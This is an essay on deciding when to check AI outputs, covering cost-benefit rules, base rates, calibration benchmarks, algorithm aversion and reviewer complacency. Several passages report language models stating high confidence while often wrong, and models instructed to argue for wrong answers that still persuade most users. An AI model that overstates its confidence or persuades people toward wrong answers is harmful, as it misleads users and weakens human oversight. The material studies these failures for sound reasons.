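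Mistakes in formal statements can be subtle. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may be much easier to prove than the one its author intended. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. A checker could accept all of those files without making a mistake.

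Reading a theorem's statement takes far less work than reading its proof. No human has read Claude's 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a mathematician can write the hypothesis itself in a few lines. A formal proof can also show that software meets its written requirements, but those requirements may be unsafe, as they were for MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Which tasks have cheap checks

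Few everyday questions have a check as strong as a proof checker, but many have a partial one.

| Task | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling hospital shifts | Test the schedule against each rule | A better schedule |
| Copying the total from an invoice | Look at the invoice | Very little |
| Writing a program | Run it on test cases | Faults on other inputs |
| Finding a court case that supports an argument | Look up the case and read it | Other cases that contradict it |
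| Marking a possible tumour on a scan | Examine the marked spot | Tumours the program did not mark |
| Predicting next year's sales | None until next year | |

It is usually easier to check that something is present than that nothing was missed. If a program marks a lump, a radiologist knows where to look, but if it reports "clear", she has to search the whole image to check the result.

It is also easier to check that an answer is acceptable than that it is the best one. A driver can quickly confirm that a delivery route visits 30 addresses in under 200 kilometres. She would need a proof or another long computation to confirm that no shorter route exists.

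Some checks take as much work as doing the task. An editor who knows both languages can check a translation, but only by reading both texts closely. Even waiting to see how things turn out may not be enough to check advice on whether to change careers, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

Users can sometimes make an answer easier to check by asking for it in a different form. If a language model summarises a 60-page contract, a reader can ask it to quote the clause behind each statement and then look up each quotation in the contract. This exposes invented clauses, but the reader will not find an important clause that the model left out unless she reads the whole contract.

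## When to accept an output unchecked, and what people do in practice

A reader who looks up every clause behind a contract summary will catch some mistakes, but the effort of checking may outweigh the harm those mistakes would have done. Whether she should check depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm a missed one would do. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from machines and reject correct advice, and most attempts to help them have changed how much they rely on a machine more than how well they choose which advice to accept.

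### When a check is worth its cost

Let *r* be the probability that an output is right and *L* the loss from a mistake that nobody catches. A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of mistakes. Without the check, the expected loss is (1 − *r*)*L*. The check removes a share *d* of that loss, so it pays when

d(1 − r)L > c

Suppose a company uses a program to fill in customs forms. An uncaught mistake costs $1,000, and a clerk can check a form for $5 and catches 90% of mistakes. If the program gets 98% of forms right, a check saves an average of 0.9 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $18, so it is worth the $5. If the program gets 99.8% right, a check saves only $1.80, and the company should accept the form unchecked. Checking breaks even when the share of forms the program gets right is *r* = 1 − *c*/(*dL*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *d* is the share of mistakes the clerk catches, and *L* is the cost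 of an uncaught mistake. In this example, *r* is about 99.4%. This assumes that correcting a mistake costs nothing and that the clerk never spoils a correct form.

The company will not know *r* exactly, so it has to allow for doubt, like the passenger on the new airliner. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the program errs on 0.1% of forms and a 10% chance that it errs on 10%, a check saves about $9.80 on average. The check is therefore worth making, even though the program is probably accurate enough not to need it.

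Checks also provide information about later outputs. A company that stops checking altogether will not notice if an update makes the program worse. Checking one form in 20, chosen at random, costs an average of 25 cents per form. If the program's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 95%, the clerk would find a mistake about once in 440 forms instead of once in 11,000.

The rule leads to bad decisions if whoever decides counts only their own losses. The Post Office would have had to pay for better checks on Horizon's figures, while sub-postmasters suffered most of the harm from the errors. *L* should include the harm to everyone affected, though the harm from a missed tumour or a wrongful conviction is hard to quantify.

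### Comparing the machine with the alternatives

The company could also give the forms to a specialist. Suppose she charges $30 a form and gets 99.9% of them right, while the program costs almost nothing to run and gets 98% right. The best choice then depends on how much a mistake would cost the company.

| Loss from an undetected mistake | Program, unchecked | Program, checked by the clerk | Specialist |
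|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2 | $5.20 | $30.10 |
| $1,000 | $20 | $7 | $31 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $205 | $130 |

Each figure is the expected cost per form, including the work and the remaining mistakes. When a mistake costs $100,000, checking the program's forms is worthwhile, but not using the program is better still.

A machine that makes many mistakes can still be worth using if the alternatives are worse. A passenger deciding whether to take a driverless taxi should compare it with the human driver she would otherwise use, not with a car that never crashes. In a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative to a program that reads scans may be that nobody reads them.

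### Why average reliability can mislead about one output

The *r* in the rule should be the program's reliability on the kind of output the user is deciding whether to accept, which can be very different from its overall reliability.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 payments at a bank are fraudulent, and that the bank's program catches 99% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The program flags 99 of the fraudulent payments and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only one in six of the 594 flagged payments is fraudulent, although the program is right about 95% of all payments. Of the 9,406 payments it doesn't flag, only one is fraudulent.

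The cause is the base rate, which here is the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. If 30% of payments were fraudulent, 89% of the same program's alarms would be correct.

The bank should therefore treat the program's two outputs differently. If a check costs $5 and catches 90% of mistakes, checking an alarm is worthwhile whenever wrongly blocking a payment costs more than about $6.70. Checking a cleared payment is worthwhile only if missing a fraud costs more than about $52,000.

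### Confidence scores

Some programs estimate the probability that an output is right, which can help a user decide whether to check it. These estimates are well calibrated if they match observed accuracy, so that about 90% of the outputs given a 90% probability are right.

Suppose the customs program gives nine forms in ten a score of 99.8% and the rest a score of 82%, and both scores are accurate. It is still right about 98% of the time overall. If the clerk checks only the low-scoring forms, the expected cost is about $4.10 per form, compared with $7 for checking every form and $20 for checking none.

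Besides being calibrated, the scores have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the program gave every form a score of 98%, its scores would match its accuracy, but the clerk would not know which forms to check.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), and lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875.

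ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used this score to test 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, and one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A single human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7%, so the volunteer's confidence must have been a better guide to which answers were right. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the test.

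Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. With only the relevant documents to search, it stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, so a user would have had little basis for choosing which to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better. When it stated at least 90% confidence, its stated confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. When Sánchez hid the relevant documents among others, its accuracy on such answers fell to 89%, but its stated confidence hardly changed. The test was small, and its grading software marked some right answers wrong, so these figures probably overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence.

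A model's stated confidence may track its accuracy on one task but not on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task about the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the model was right or higher when it was wrong. Users therefore need evidence that a model's confidence tracks its accuracy on similar questions before they rely on it.

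A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses, unlike most benchmarks, which reward guessing over abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate of hallucination, or answering wrongly instead of declining. For a user who cannot check answers, the more knowledgeable model may not be the better choice. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model answers all of them and gets 79 right, while another declines 25, gets 70 right and 5 wrong. Then 21% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of the second's.

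### Overreliance and underreliance

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, in which people's trust matches what the system can do.

Recent experiments usually apply these ideas to single outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

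These definitions make measurement easy, but they do not always identify unreasonable behaviour. If the customs program is right 99.8% of the time and a check costs more than it saves, the company should accept every form. By the experimental definition, it overrelies on every form that contains a mistake, even though it made the best decision it could with the information it had. An experiment shows a failure of judgement if people could have done better with the time and evidence they had.

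### Abandoning algorithms and preferring them

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of underreliance, from five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast business students' percentile ranks in their class. One group saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results. Another made its own 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

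People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the group that had seen no forecasts and 2.49 in the group that had seen only the model's. People's confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly after they saw their own errors. Choosing their own forecasts was a mistake, because the model's would have earned an average of $1.78 and theirs $1.38. In two other studies, participants estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it.

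People could reasonably lose some confidence in the model, because its forecasts of students' performance were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which may have been worse than they expected. But they should have compared it with the alternative, which was even less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people use an imperfect algorithm more if they can adjust its forecasts.

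Other experiments found that people prefer advice from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. They then told everyone that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. Some participants read that this estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it came from earlier participants. Logg and colleagues measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

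weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People estimated a man's weight, then revised their estimates after hearing advice that he weighed 163 pounds. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have done better to move further. The difference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%).

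Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the romantic attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. Professionals who regularly make forecasts, including national security experts, relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

The two sets of results are compatible. The participants in *Algorithm appreciation* had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Even in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than they chose the human. People seem to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors. They also favour their own judgement over anyone else's, so they look more averse to algorithms when the alternative is their own forecast.

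### How people and AI perform together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better (Hedges' *g*) than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

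Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), by the same researchers, analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people or AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and results varied greatly between experiments, so these averages are weak evidence about any particular job.

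A team can do worse than its better member if the weaker member often overrules the stronger. For example, a doctor may give his own reading of a scan too much weight against that of a more accurate program. Having a person check a capable AI system may still be worthwhile, because an average score may count trivial and fatal mistakes equally, and a person who is worse at the task overall may still catch some of the fatal ones.

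### When people cannot see the mistakes

People can learn to distrust a bad AI adviser, but they need to find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. The researchers instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

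When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed advisers with a good history 67% of the time and advisers with a bad history 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no less likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong. They tended to rely heavily on a good adviser from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

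Feedback did not always protect people. The last conversation in the first experiment was about a question participants were unsure of, and the model persuaded 61% of them even after being wrong in four earlier conversations. The participants were students, and the model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Few ordinary assistants are wrong every time, so their users have even less chance of noticing a pattern.

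Participants in the fourth experiment followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This difference and the early reliance on models fit the results of *Algorithm appreciation*, while the fall in reliance after feedback fits those of *Algorithm Aversion*. But participants in *Algorithm Aversion* saw the correct answer after every forecast. People who ask a language model for career or medical advice may not learn for years whether it was right, so overreliance seems the greater danger for them.

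Users can look for feedback themselves, but access to AI may make them less likely to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites 2024 research in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse.

### Why checkers become less watchful

A reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day and misses nothing will find about one mistake a day if the program is right 98% of the time, and about one every 20 working days if it improves to 99.9%. She then spends nearly all her effort confirming that outputs were right, so it is natural for her to read less closely.

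Rare things are also harder to notice. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. In a simulation the same year, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them when aircraft would pass too close together. When the device failed, considerably fewer controllers noticed the danger than when they worked without the device.

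A better program can lead to more undetected mistakes if its reviewer becomes less attentive. Suppose a program errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, so 1% of cases end in an undetected mistake. If the program's error rate falls to 2% but the reviewer now catches only 40% of the mistakes, that share rises to 1.2%. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, fewer mistakes go undetected than in either earlier case, even if the reviewer catches none. The danger is greatest when a program errs rarely enough that its reviewer stops paying attention, but still too often to be used without review.

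It is sometimes right to check a program less when it becomes more reliable. But a reviewer may check less because the program seems to be working, without knowing how many mistakes she has missed. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence warrants. They suggest that satisfactory use widens the gap, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They offer no measurements, but this is what one would expect from the no-feedback results in Jones and colleagues.

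An organisation can also overestimate a reviewer who has no real chance of finding mistakes. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of AI coding agents that ask a person to approve a command whose consequences the person cannot realistically assess in time. Here *d* is close to zero, even though the approval looks like a safeguard. Lumbroso recommends that every important choice come with a statement, testable by others, of what would have changed it.

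### What has helped

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that most remedies for overreliance either encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves or help them judge how reliable the system is.

Explanations, the most obvious remedy, often make people accept more advice without making them better at judging it. Lumbroso describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations increased acceptance of an AI system's recommendations whether or not they were correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. With only an overall recommendation, people accepted correct advice or rejected incorrect advice in 61.8% of cases. When they also saw explanations and a separate recommendation based on each type of input, this rose to 66.9%, still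 below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The improvement came from accepting more advice, not from getting better at telling good advice from bad.

This may also explain why *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. If the AI is better than the person, anything that makes the person follow it more often will improve the results. The same explanations would harm the results if the AI were worse than the person.

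Sources seem to help more than explanations alone, because users can check them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanations contained noticeable inconsistencies.

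Warnings can reduce overreliance without improving people's choices. The same paper describes a 400-person test of three interventions: a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some people became more confident after making poor decisions. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a warning makes people reject an extra 10% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they will avoid one mistake and lose nine correct answers.

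*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises several other approaches. People relied less on a language model's answers when these expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but…". Such phrases are useful if they appear mostly in wrong answers, which again depends on the model's calibration. Making people think before they accept advice, for example by having them write down their own answer first, can reduce overreliance, though they tend to like such systems less. Questions that prompted users to reason about a model's answers helped them spot flawed claims. People also overrelied less when checking was more worthwhile, which is consistent with the rule for when to check. An organisation could make checking more worthwhile by making it quicker or by paying reviewers for the mistakes they find.

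An organisation can also plant known mistakes among the outputs a reviewer reads, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. This makes mistakes less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert, and lets the organisation measure how many they catch. If a supervisor plants 20 mistakes in customs forms and the clerk finds eight, then *d* is about 0.4 instead of the 0.9 the company assumed. At that rate, a $5 check costs more than it saves once the program gets more than about 98.8% of forms right, so the company should improve the checking or stop paying for it.

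Dividing the work may be better than having a person review everything. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. At the bank, staff could investigate the 594 alarms and a random sample of the other 9,406 payments, and leave the rest to the program. About one alarm in six would be a real fraud, which is enough for staff to keep looking.
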